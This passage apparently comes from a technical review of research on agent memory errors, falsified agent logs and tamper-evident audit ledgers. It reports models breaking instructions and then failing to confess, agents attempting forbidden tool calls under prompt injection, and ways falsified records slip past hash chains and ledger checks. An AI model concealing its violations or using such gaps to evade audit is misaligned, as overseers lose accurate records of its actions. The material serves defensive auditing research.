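The agents in those tests had only the claim and their own reasoning. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested agents that could also consult the original trace. These agents turn past runs into short lessons for later tasks. The lessons can be wrong because the agent knows only whether a run succeeded, not which of its actions caused the result.

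The researchers first collected 355 failures with memory on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without it. A language model compared each failed run with a run without memory and classified the cause. It traced 184 failures, or 52%, to a memory item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases. In the others, the agent applied a valid item outside its scope (41), misused it (45) or overlooked a better one (28). The remaining 171 failures had no apparent link to memory. In one household simulation, the agent's memory included a lesson that a task was finished once an object stood beside a lit lamp, although the run that produced the lesson contradicted this.

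The WikiTrace system links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the complete run. The agent can read these files but not change them. Its prompt includes advice to consult them when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and whenever an action fails.

Average scores can conceal harm, because memory may help with some tasks while causing failures on others. The researchers therefore ran each task three times without memory, took the majority result as the reference, and measured two rates:

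- **Gain** is the probability that the agent succeeds with memory on a task that it usually failed without it.
- **Regression** is the probability that it fails with memory on a task that it usually solved without it.

An agent's results vary from run to run, so some regressions would occur even if memory had no effect. To measure this, the researchers ran the agent three more times without memory.

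| Condition | Average score | Gain compared with a rerun | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | – | 9.7% on the rerun |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | +27 points | 6.5% |
| Lessons with source runs | 90.2 | +35 points | 4.5% |

The 9.7% shows how much chance contributes to the measure. Lessons reduced regressions below that level even without access to the source runs, and access reduced them further. Wrong or misapplied lessons caused 13 regressions in WikiTrace, compared with 26 in the lessons-only version.

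The evidence that source access helps is encouraging but limited. The average scores come from three trials, with standard deviations of 2.5 points for lessons only and 1.6 for WikiTrace, so a difference of 3.2 points is not very large. WikiTrace also had a different prompt, and its runs scored higher than the lessons-only version even when the agent never opened a source, so reading sources can't explain the entire improvement.

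The experiment also assumed that the original trace was accurate. If a tool had falsely returned "done", the trace would have appeared to confirm that the action had succeeded. Checking the trace would also not reveal an action missing from it, such as the €1,500 payment.

### Errors that persist in memory

Without such a check, a false note can continue to have an effect after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty lesson influences a run, the harness stores that run, and the agent later draws a new lesson with the same fault from it. Deleting the first lesson doesn't change the runs it has already influenced.

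They tested a design that keeps traces and outcomes but discards each lesson after one task. They compared it with other kinds of memory over ten rounds of learning, on three benchmarks with three models. It succeeded more often than memory with traces alone in all nine combinations of benchmark and model. Keeping permanent lessons alongside the traces did worse than traces alone in seven of the nine. On science tasks with Llama 4 Scout, for example, the success rates were 20.0% with traces alone, 7.2% with traces and permanent lessons, and 30.6% with temporary lessons.

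These results support keeping the original evidence and treating conclusions as replaceable, but they don't prove that the proposed cycle caused the difference. Although faulty lessons were associated with later faulty ones, temporary lessons may also have helped because they suited the current task better.

Errors can also persist when an agent keeps rewriting a single summary. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed false claims through one run and found that some survived even though new observations contradicted them. A single run isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

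In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answered questions from records in an append-only memory and added each answer to it. The researchers started the memory with a chosen share of false records, often 90%. In most runs, the memory then drifted towards being either mostly accurate or almost entirely false. Of 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only 3.6% ended in what the researchers had defined as the middle range.

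False records can spread when an agent copies them into new answers. Suppose 1% of the records are false and the agent reads five random records before each answer. It will see a false record before about 5% of its answers. If it copies that record more than one time in five, more than 1% of its new answers will be false and the false share will grow; at a lower copying rate, the share will shrink. In general, the threshold is 1/*k* when the agent reads *k* records. Comparing a model's measured copying rate with this threshold correctly predicted whether the false share would grow or shrink in 353 of 360 runs with real facts.

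Two obvious remedies failed. Accepting only records that agreed with the rest of the store helped false records when they were the majority, and marking where records came from made no difference unless the mark was related to their accuracy. The timing of checks mattered more than their number. The first few steps largely determined a run's outcome, which supports checking early. These results come from stores that the researchers filled with falsehoods and from agents that read records at random. Selecting records by similarity to the question instead changed the share of runs that became almost entirely false by 50 percentage points.

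None of this justifies deleting old entries from an audit log, but an agent shouldn't rely on them all equally as working memory. The harness can keep a false note in the log but remove it from the agent's memory, or always show the note with its correction.

### Cleaning the history while the error remains

Editing an agent's history can make the agent less reliable when its environment stays the same. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* by stopping agents during a task, saving the history and the state of the environment, and letting another model continue from that point.

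The first experiment used 319 points at which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan. The wrong value stayed in the environment in every condition, but the history varied. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every point, and the researchers measured what share of the next few incorrect or unfinished entries each model got right.

| History given to the model | Share of entries right |
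|---|---|
| Original history, with the error | 50% |
| Error replaced by a false record of the correct action | 44% |
| Original history with a neutral note | 51% |
| Original history with a note giving the error and correct value | 66% |

The second and fourth conditions contained the same correct value. It helped when a note presented it as a correction still to be made, but hurt when the history presented it as work already done. This may be because agents use the history to decide what is left to do. However, the two conditions also differed in who seemed to supply the value and where it appeared in the history, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of truth.

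The second experiment varied the environment as well. At a point where an agent had written to a database, the researchers either kept the write or undid it, and showed the next model a receipt that reported either success or failure. The figures are the shares of tasks that the models completed:

| State of the database | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The write is missing | 28% | 45% |
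| The write is present | 49% | 38% |

The true receipt gave the better result whether the write was present or missing. The advantage of a success receipt over a failure receipt was 27 points higher when the write was present than when it was missing, and this difference was clearly positive in six of eight models. The failure receipt also stated that no data had changed, so part of its advantage may come from that extra information.

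A payment wrongly reported as successful can leave a supplier unpaid, and one wrongly reported as failed can lead the agent to pay twice. The first experiment also gives a practical reason for an audit routine to append corrections instead of rewriting old entries, because the next agent to read the history may do better if it can see both the error and the correction. Someone must first check that the correction matches what actually happened.

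The same work suggests that comparing an agent's memory only with its log can miss mistakes. In 393 of 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the environment contained a wrong value that a tool's receipt had confirmed as entered. The log of such an action can be accurate, because the agent did enter that value. To find the mistake, an auditor has to compare the value with what the task required.

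### Training agents to report honestly

Developers can also try to make the agent's own account more reliable. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer, in which it lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, assesses whether it followed them, and mentions any doubts.

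The method depends on scoring the answer and the confession separately. If one score covered both, a model that took a shortcut might lose reward by admitting it. Instead, a judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the result doesn't change the answer's score. The researchers expect the model to learn honesty as long as telling the truth satisfies the judge more easily than inventing a convincing cover story.

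In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure depends on both how often the model broke its instructions and how often it then failed to confess. If it broke them in 20% of cases, for example, it concealed or missed 22% of its violations. Training made the confessions modestly more honest. The researchers attributed many of the failures to confess to confusion, meaning the model didn't realise it had done anything wrong.

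A simple prompt can help in narrower cases. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state whether its lookup had succeeded or failed before it answered. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse. They explain that the original prompts gave the model no named way to report a failed lookup. The model's statements about whether the lookup had worked were accurate at least 99.7% of the time, so ordinary software could use them to flag failures. However, each test involved only a single lookup, and an agent has many more chances to overlook or forget an error during a long task.

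An agent's honest reports can contain information that no outside record has. A bank's records can show that the agent paid €9,800, but not that the agent was unsure whether anyone had approved it. If the agent reported that doubt, an auditor would know where to look first. Such reports may be especially useful for actions that leave no trace elsewhere, such as deciding to skip a check.

But an honest agent can report only what it can access, so after compaction it could sincerely repeat "paid A and B, no problems".

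Developers also need reliable outside records to measure how often confessions are accurate and to avoid rewarding a model for a convincing but false account. An audit should therefore check the agent's report against the log and the bank's ledger, even when the agent reports no problems.

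## Experiments on who can detect a false record

An auditor who suspects a false log can verify the harness's own hash chain, read the log closely, or compare it with a record that another party kept. *Hearsay* tests all three methods on coding agents. The researchers ran the agents in a sandbox, falsified some of the resulting records, and measured how often each method exposed the change.

### How the experiment worked

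The researchers used five harnesses: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. The agents worked on fourteen tasks, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreate failures from production systems in small projects with synthetic data. The other six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The researchers ran each harness on each task twice and repeated the runs with models from three companies.

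| Model that did the work | Harnesses | Runs | Altered records | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 140 | 115 | Testing readers and developing the outside check |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 140 | 115 | Testing the check on new records |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 84 | 66 | Testing the check with every rule fixed in advance |

The readers were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V4 Pro and a panel of volunteers. A model reader received the record of one run, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written. It had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the program, and judge whether anyone had altered the record, quoting the passages behind each answer.

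A program then found each quotation in the material and labelled its author as the agent, the harness filing a tool's output, or a party outside the harness. In one record, a tool's output showed that a test file was unchanged, and the agent then wrote "All checks pass". A quotation from the tool's output counted as corroborated, but one from the agent's sentence did not. This standard is lenient because the harness could have falsified the tool's output when filing it. A stricter label, "witnessed", covered only text from outside the harness. Five people checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 82.

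The researchers made each altered record by copying a genuine one and changing it in one place. They removed an entry, rewrote one (for instance, changing a failed test to a passed one), or added one for something that never happened.

Clumsy edits would have made detection too easy, so the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 5 each original beside its altered copy and asked which was which. They revised their editing program five times, until the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 58%, which is not significantly better than chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro still picked the altered copy in 61% of pairs, so some edits probably left slight traces.

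### Hash chains on false entries

To test the harness's own protection, the researchers added a hash chain to aider's record and made aider falsify the record during the run. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a claim that the agent had rerun all the tests and they had passed. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

Zhao and colleagues' lemma already implied this result for omissions, and in both sets of runs the harness computed the hashes over the false text. The runs therefore demonstrate the result in working software more than they add new evidence.

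### What readers notice

Readers were good at working out what had been wrong with the program, but much worse at noticing a false record:

| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

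When the models were given only the final code, they identified the fault in at most 17% of runs, so the record clearly helped them. But a reader can diagnose a bug correctly from a record that omits or misstates other parts of the run.

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged more records overall. Both Gemini and Claude flagged altered records at a rate about 43 percentage points higher than clean ones. The researchers had shortened the records by replacing some repeated text with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten percentage points.

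At these rates, most of the records a reader flagged would be clean when false records are rare. If 10 of 1,000 records were false, Claude would flag about 5 of them and about 50 clean records. Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of them and more than 400 clean ones.

Missing entries were especially hard to notice. Claude flagged 66% of the records with an added entry, but only 39% of those with a missing one. DeepSeek flagged 80% of the records with an added entry and 22% of those with a missing one, barely above its 20% rate on clean records. Larger changes were no easier to find. Claude flagged between 44% and 53% of altered records whether the changed entry was short or long.

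The researchers also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts of the runs. Claude doubted 5 of 13 honest records and 7 of 14 with a missing reply, a difference too small to be useful. But it doubted all 14 records with the invented claim about tests, because they showed no output from such a test run. DeepSeek doubted 11 of 14 honest records and 11 of 14 with the invented claim, so its doubts were uninformative.

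How the auditor phrases the question also matters. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented claim as the agent's report in all 14 cases without challenging it. An auditor who uses a model should therefore ask it explicitly which claims lack supporting output.

Models also overrated their evidence. Besides quoting passages, each model had to say which of them were corroborated:

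| Reader | Corroborated, according to the model | Corroborated, according to the program | Witnessed outside the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 41% | 16% |

The last column is low partly because the experiment gave readers only two items from outside the harness to cite. That limit does not explain the gap between the first two columns. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude would again overstate its corroborated share by at least 10 points, and the gap was 30 points. Software that has a record of who wrote each passage should therefore label the passage with its author instead of leaving the reader to judge who wrote it.

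When the models were given an outside record to read, the ledger described below, they were about as likely as before to name the fault, and the corroborated share of their quotations hardly changed. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the agent said them. The models were not asked to use the ledger to find alterations, so they might do better with that instruction.

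### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

The method that worked best relied on a second writer, meaning a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so the researchers recorded both:

- A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply.
- The sandbox logged every process that the harness started and every file it changed.

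Both logs went into an append-only ledger with a hash chain, and a public timestamping service signed the ledger's latest hash. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the sandbox blocked every network route except the proxy, and the harness had no permission to write the ledger's outside entries.

A program then compared the record with the ledger in both directions. It counted text found only in the ledger as an omission, and text found only in the record as a fabrication or a rewrite. The program needed 15 to 26 lines of rules for each record format, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes to the record without sending it to the model. For example, the last tool output of a run is often in the record but was never sent, because no further call to the model follows.

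On the 28 aider runs with false entries, this comparison found every one. The results on altered copies were:

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs, with the original available for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
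| GPT-5.5 runs with cline and opencode, added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the Claude runs, 15 of the 17 misses were in SWE-agent's format, where the program checked only for omissions.

The single false alarm in the DeepSeek runs understates the program's false alarm rate, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after seeing those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the program would have flagged 37 of the 115 clean records. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers committed the rules and exemptions to a repository before the first run, and the program wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but these were real gaps that SWE-agent had left.

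The program flagged no clean records, but this would also be true of a program that never raised an alarm. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 clean records with ledgers from runs of other tasks, and the program flagged all of them. Even if the 84 records used to measure false alarms were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of about 3.5%, and these records come from only fourteen tasks.

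The scoring program registered in advance gave a total of 47 of 56, because it could not read opencode's exported database properly and found only 3 of 8 omissions there. After the researchers decoded the export, the same comparison found all 8, which raised the total to 52.

The overhead was modest. The proxy typically added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger had to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, but it actually took up 2.78 times as much because SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent rewrite their whole file at every step and the prototype kept every version.

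### What the ledger missed

One undetected edit in the GPT-5.5 runs changed the last tool output from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The harness had never sent that output to the model, so the proxy had no copy to compare it with. This gap matters because the last output of a run is often the test result that shows whether the work succeeded.

The program also accepted false entries that repeated genuine text. The researchers gave an attacking model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add one false passage to each of 100 records. The program rejected all 65 passages that were newly written but accepted all 35 that reused a sentence from the same record, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the text. A check with this weakness would let the payments log list the €4,200 payment to supplier A twice when the bank had made it once.

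The researchers then required each passage in the ledger to account for only one passage in the record, except for tool outputs, which some harnesses legitimately store twice. The attacker knew about this change in the second round of 50 attempts and still failed every time. The stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records.

If the harness falsifies a tool's output before passing it on, the model, the record and the proxy all receive the same false text. The researchers created this case by changing mini-SWE-agent to present a failed test as passed. There was a failed result to falsify in 11 of 14 runs.

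The sandbox exposed all 11 because it had logged each test's exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it finishes. Zero normally means success, and these tests had returned other values. The same check flagged none of 14 honest runs. But an exit code shows only that the test failed, so it cannot reveal other changes to the output.

The agent fixed the bug in 12 of the 14 runs despite the false test results. In the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly concluded from the record alone that the bug remained. When it also had the ledger, it wrongly concluded both times that the agent had fixed the bug. Two runs prove little, but they suggest that a model reader may be more easily misled when two sources repeat the same false message.

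The operator who runs the sandbox could falsify the ledger and the record together. But the model's provider may have its own copy of each call, which the operator cannot change. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the later runs with cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of the calls, so the rest could not be checked against a copy outside the operator's control.

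### Records from existing software

*Hearsay* examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable. A finer rating of session records put fourteen of the frameworks in the lowest category, for software that keeps no lasting record or that rewrites or deletes its record in normal use.

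The sixteen include Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, but not Claude Code, whose source is not public. Four of them had seen almost no development in the previous year. A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard. Two people reviewed 33 verdicts on other properties and agreed with 26, just under the researchers' target of 80%. They did not review this property, so the result depends on agreement between two models. It also covers only what the frameworks provide, and a firm can add its own outside record.

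The ledger revealed a fault in SWE-agent that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent refuses the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It also saves neither when it refuses a reply because a call contains an argument it doesn't accept.

This happened in 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of the model's 412 tool calls, 37 were missing from the saved records. SWE-agent had refused 21 because they came in groups and 14 because they included an argument it did not accept. The researchers could not explain the other two. Each record still read as complete and orderly.

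Refused calls have no outside effects, so comparing the log with a bank's ledger would not reveal these gaps. But an auditor may need to know what an agent attempted. If the payments harness discarded refusals, the log would omit the one at 09:05 and show only the successful payment to supplier B five minutes later.

The researchers found 33 records that would mislead a reader among 365 unaltered ones. Of these 33, 31 came from the SWE-agent harness, so the total reflects that harness more than it does how often agent records are wrong in general.

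Deployed agents also tend to trust their own records. In tests reported in *Ring-0 by Default*, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user when they resumed a session. This is a further reason to keep logs where the agent can't write to them. Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose such a design for the software company JFrog in *Agentic process evidence*, but they have not yet tested it in operation.

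### From the sandbox to ordinary use

The ledger was unusually complete because every model call in the sandbox had to pass through the proxy. In a firm, an agent may have routes that bypass both records, and comparing the records would then show no discrepancy.

The tasks were also short and involved only programming. Agents that work for days produce longer records, compact their context and carry notes between sessions, and the experiment did not test whether readers or the program can detect false records under these conditions. A longer record gives a reader more to overlook. It also gives the program more entries to compare, but the program compares each one in the same way.

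Almost all the altered records contained a single change. Someone who really wanted to falsify a record might change several entries so that they support one another. This would probably make the record more convincing to a reader, but also leave more entries that the program could find don't match the ledger. The experiment did not measure either effect.

Evidence from outside the harness can also help detect attacks when the harness's record is accurate. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected 4,047 sessions in which an agent did ordinary work or encountered an attack, such as a tampered tool or hidden instructions in a file. For each session, they kept the agent's transcript, the list of tools offered to it, and a log of requests its tools made to the operating system, such as requests to open a file or a network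 connection.

The researchers tested ten detectors on the transcript and tool list, on the operating-system log, and on both together. The detectors generally worked best with both, because each source exposed some attacks that the other largely missed. This supports keeping both kinds of record, though they measured attack detection and did not falsify any transcripts.

King and colleagues labelled the sessions in a way that may make detection look easier than it is. They counted an attack as successful only if its effects appeared in the evidence they had collected, so an attack that left no trace there did not count as a miss. Their recorder also ran in the same container as the agent, and they acknowledge that a malicious agent could try to interfere with it. The recorder would log such attempts, but the detectors did not use those entries.

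## Logging systems built and measured

*Hearsay* describes a ledger built for a single experiment. Other developers have built logging systems for everyday use and mostly measured their speed, cost and whether they expose altered entries. Very few have measured whether every action reaches the log.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder, which Bindschaedler and colleagues presented in September 2026, is a Python prototype of about 1,500 lines. It intercepts an agent's tool calls and writes an entry with eight fields for each. For the €9,800 payment to supplier B, an entry could look like this:

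| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments the model proposed | Pay €9,800 to B |
| Policy evaluation | The rules checked and their verdicts | Over the limit, needs approval |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they were shown | The approver's name and the text of the request |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The request sent to the bank |
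| Effects | The result or error | The bank's confirmation |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the sources the agent had used | B's invoice |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's and tools' code | The version of the payment tool |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent passed on the task, and with what authority | None |

The third field would record whether anyone approved the 09:10 payment, which the payments log does not show. The recorder omits the model's reasoning by design, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

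Each entry contains the hash of the one before. After a set number of entries, 100 in the main tests, the recorder closes a batch, computes its Merkle root *Mₜ* and combines it with the value for the previous batch:

*Rₜ* = *H*(*Mₜ* ‖ *Rₜ₋₁*)

It then anchors *Rₜ* on a public blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches. The entries' contents stay off the blockchain, and the recorder can encrypt each entry under a separate key. An operator can then show an auditor three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest.

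*Speed and storage.* In tests with 10,000 events, the full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. Without any protection, the eight fields and their encoding took 476 bytes and 6 microseconds per event, so they accounted for most of the extra space. The hash chain, batches and anchors added about 42 microseconds and 36 bytes. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. Even that is short compared with a language model call, which usually takes seconds.

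The researchers estimated the cost of anchoring by measuring the computation each anchor needed on a test network and multiplying it by assumed fees. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Batches of ten would raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23, but at one event per second, no entry would wait more than about ten seconds for its anchor.

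*Detection.* The researchers inserted each kind of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | With public anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Deleted entry | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapped entries | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forked history | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

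The chain missed only changes to the last entry, which the batch's Merkle root also covers. Only the anchors exposed forks. The checks raised no false alarms.

These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as designed. They also depend on the attacker leaving the other hashes unchanged. An attacker who recomputed those hashes and the stored Merkle roots would have passed every check except the comparison with the anchors.

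The workloads were mainly synthetic tool calls generated by a program. The only real data were 38 events from five SWE-agent runs, used to check speed and storage. The researchers also state that the design does not aim for completeness. It protects the events that reach the recorder, and an event that never arrives leaves no gap in the batch. They suggest remote attestation of the component that executes tool calls but haven't built it.

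The eight fields also made incidents easier to investigate. In a simulated prompt injection, a text search for safety checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just the relevant one. However, the researchers had planted the failure and written the queries themselves, and a mature logging product would probably have done better than plain text search.

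### Where the recorder sits and who holds the keys

How easily an agent can avoid or attack a recorder depends partly on where the recorder runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) puts its recorder partly inside the agent's own program. A library modifies the software that calls the model, pauses each tool call and sends it to a gateway. The gateway searches the call's arguments for 22 suspicious patterns, applies the firm's rules, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. AEGIS signs each record with a key specific to the agent and links the records in a hash chain.

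In tests, the Aegis gateway stopped all 48 attacks that the researchers had assembled from known techniques and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds. The researchers did not test the log against tampering, and their threat model excludes calls that bypass the library.

Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, runs on a separate machine. Each user message carries a code computed with that user's secret key, and every tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. The gateway can therefore trace a payment to the person whose message led to it, even if an invoice contains hidden text attributed to the firm's owner.

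Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios. Fourteen of the models attempted at least one forbidden action, and the gateway blocked every attempt. As Kodathala acknowledges, this was predictable because the policy denied those tools to the user. The published experiments don't test whether the log's chain exposes edits and deletions, though the software's own unit tests do. Because the gateway holds a copy of each user's key and could forge a user's message, the record can convince the operator but not an outsider who distrusts the operator.

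Kodathala also offers three ways to stop an agent from bypassing the gateway. A checking program rejects configurations that leave the agent's built-in tools switched on. The operator can put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The gateway can hold all the passwords and use them only for calls it has approved, so an agent that bypassed it could not log in to the bank. These measures do more to make the log complete than a stronger hash or signature would.

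In Gupta's *Verifiability-First Agents*, a separate service on the same machine holds the signing key and signs a receipt for every tool call. "Audit agents", a mix of fixed rules and small models, check each receipt on arrival against a written specification of what the agent may do. If something looks wrong, the system requires the agent to explain, and it can pause the agent or block its tools.

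Over 150 test runs, this system took an average of 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor and 35.4 seconds with no verifier. The full sequence of actions could be reconstructed in 85% of runs, compared with 73% for the simpler monitor and 62% with no verifier. However, the paper's text reports a 12.4% improvement in detection time over the simpler monitor and a false alarm rate below 7%, while its table implies a 45% improvement and lists a 9% false alarm rate. In 15% of runs, the receipts did not yield the full sequence, which is hard to reconcile with Gupta's claim that no operation can go undetected.

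| System | Where it intercepts calls | Who holds the keys | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder | Between the agent and its tools | The operator, who signs the anchors | Versions of itself with fewer protections |
| Aegis | Library in the agent's program, and a gateway | One signing key per agent | No other protective system |
| aiAuthZ | Gateway on a separate machine | The gateway and the users share secret keys | Kodathala's simplified versions of two other designs |
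| Verifiability-First Agents | Between the agent and its tools | A signing service on the same machine | No verifier, and a simple log monitor |

The delays these projects report are not comparable. Aegis's 8.3 milliseconds include sending the call to the gateway and back, while Kodathala's figure of at most 0.03 milliseconds covers only the decision inside the gateway. *Governed MCP* (2026) places the recorder in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and reports 0.73 microseconds to add one entry to its hash chain. All these delays are small enough that speed is a poor reason to leave an agent's log unprotected.

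### Sealing an agent's notes between sessions

An agent's notes need protection too, because someone could change them while no session is running. *The Agent Record* (1F916 Protocol Project, 2026) proposes a way to detect such changes. It is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed it.

The draft describes a registry that keeps an append-only log for each agent. The registry signs a Merkle root of the log every five minutes, and independent witnesses check and countersign it. It never stores the notes themselves, only their hashes, which the draft calls seals. For the payments agent, an evening and the following morning would go like this:

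1. At the end of the session, the agent saves its notes, which contain supplier B's account number and the line "paid A and B, no problems".
2. The harness computes the SHA-256 hash of the file and sends it to the registry, signed with the agent's key.
3. The registry adds the hash to the agent's log and includes it in the next signed root, which a witness countersigns.
4. The next morning, before loading the notes, the harness hashes the file again and compares the result with the latest seal.
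5. If the hashes match, the harness loads the notes. If they differ, the file has changed since the evening, and the harness should alert a person.

If an intruder replaced B's account number overnight, the hashes would differ. The mismatch doesn't show what changed, so the firm needs a backup to restore the right number. A colleague who corrected the notes in good faith would cause the same mismatch and would have to seal the new version. The comparison also has to use the latest seal, because last week's notes would still match last week's seal.

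A match proves that the notes are unchanged, but not that they were true. The sealed file still contains "no problems" and omits the refusal and the €1,500 payment. *The Agent Record* does not allow a checking program to present a seal as confirmation of the contents.

A seal also doesn't help if the notes are corrupted before the session ends. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for the AI assistant OpenClaw that instructed the agent to modify MEMORY.md, a file that influences its later behaviour. A malicious add-on could plant instructions this way, and the harness would then seal the altered file as genuine.

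The draft also requires the registry to disclose who holds each agent's key. If the hosting company holds it, a signature proves only that someone with access to it sealed the notes. An operator who fully controls the software can still make the agent do anything, including skip the morning check. But anyone else who receives the notes can compare them with the seal.

More than 600 agents use the project's own registry. No outside developer has yet rebuilt the checking program from the draft alone, but two have reviewed the existing program. Each found a case in which it verified a signature with a key taken from the file it was checking, so a forger could have invented a history, signed it with a new key and supplied both together. The draft now requires a separate verdict, "unanchored", for any record whose keys all came from the record itself. After these reviews, the project found that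 its program would also accept forged Merkle proofs for logs of more than 2³² entries, because the programming language truncated large numbers to 32 bits. In every case the hash functions and signatures were sound, and the fault was in the program that used them.

### A scale for comparing systems

Nian and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging whether an auditor can reach a defensible verdict about an agent:

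| Dimension | Question | What to measure | The payments log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded, and share of the necessary details | Two of the three completed payments |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, including retries and approvals | No answer to the request for approval |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Share of rules that the log can decide | Cannot decide whether the 09:10 payment had approval |
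| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions traced back to the person who started them | No record of who gave the agent its task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | One of four levels | A hash chain |

A log can do well on one dimension and badly on another. For example, one that records every payment but not the recipients would be of little use. Missing fields can also matter more than missing events. If a rule requires approval and the log has no field for approvals, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains.

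The four levels of evidence integrity are:

- **Level 0:** anyone with access can change entries undetected.
- **Level 1:** the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- **Level 2:** a hash chain links the entries.
- **Level 3:** digital signatures let outsiders verify the entries without relying on the original system.

Nian and colleagues put Aegis at level 3. The levels don't always rank logs by how well they withstand an attack. A log on write-once storage could be at level 1 yet be harder to falsify than a level 2 chain whose owner can recompute every hash. The scale also has no level for outside anchors, although an operator with the signing key can rewrite a level 3 log and sign it again. Zhao and colleagues proved that even an anchored log can lack actions.

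The share of an agent's actions that the log records is the hardest measure to apply, because the total number of actions has to come from a source outside the log. Where no outside record exists, the share is unknown.

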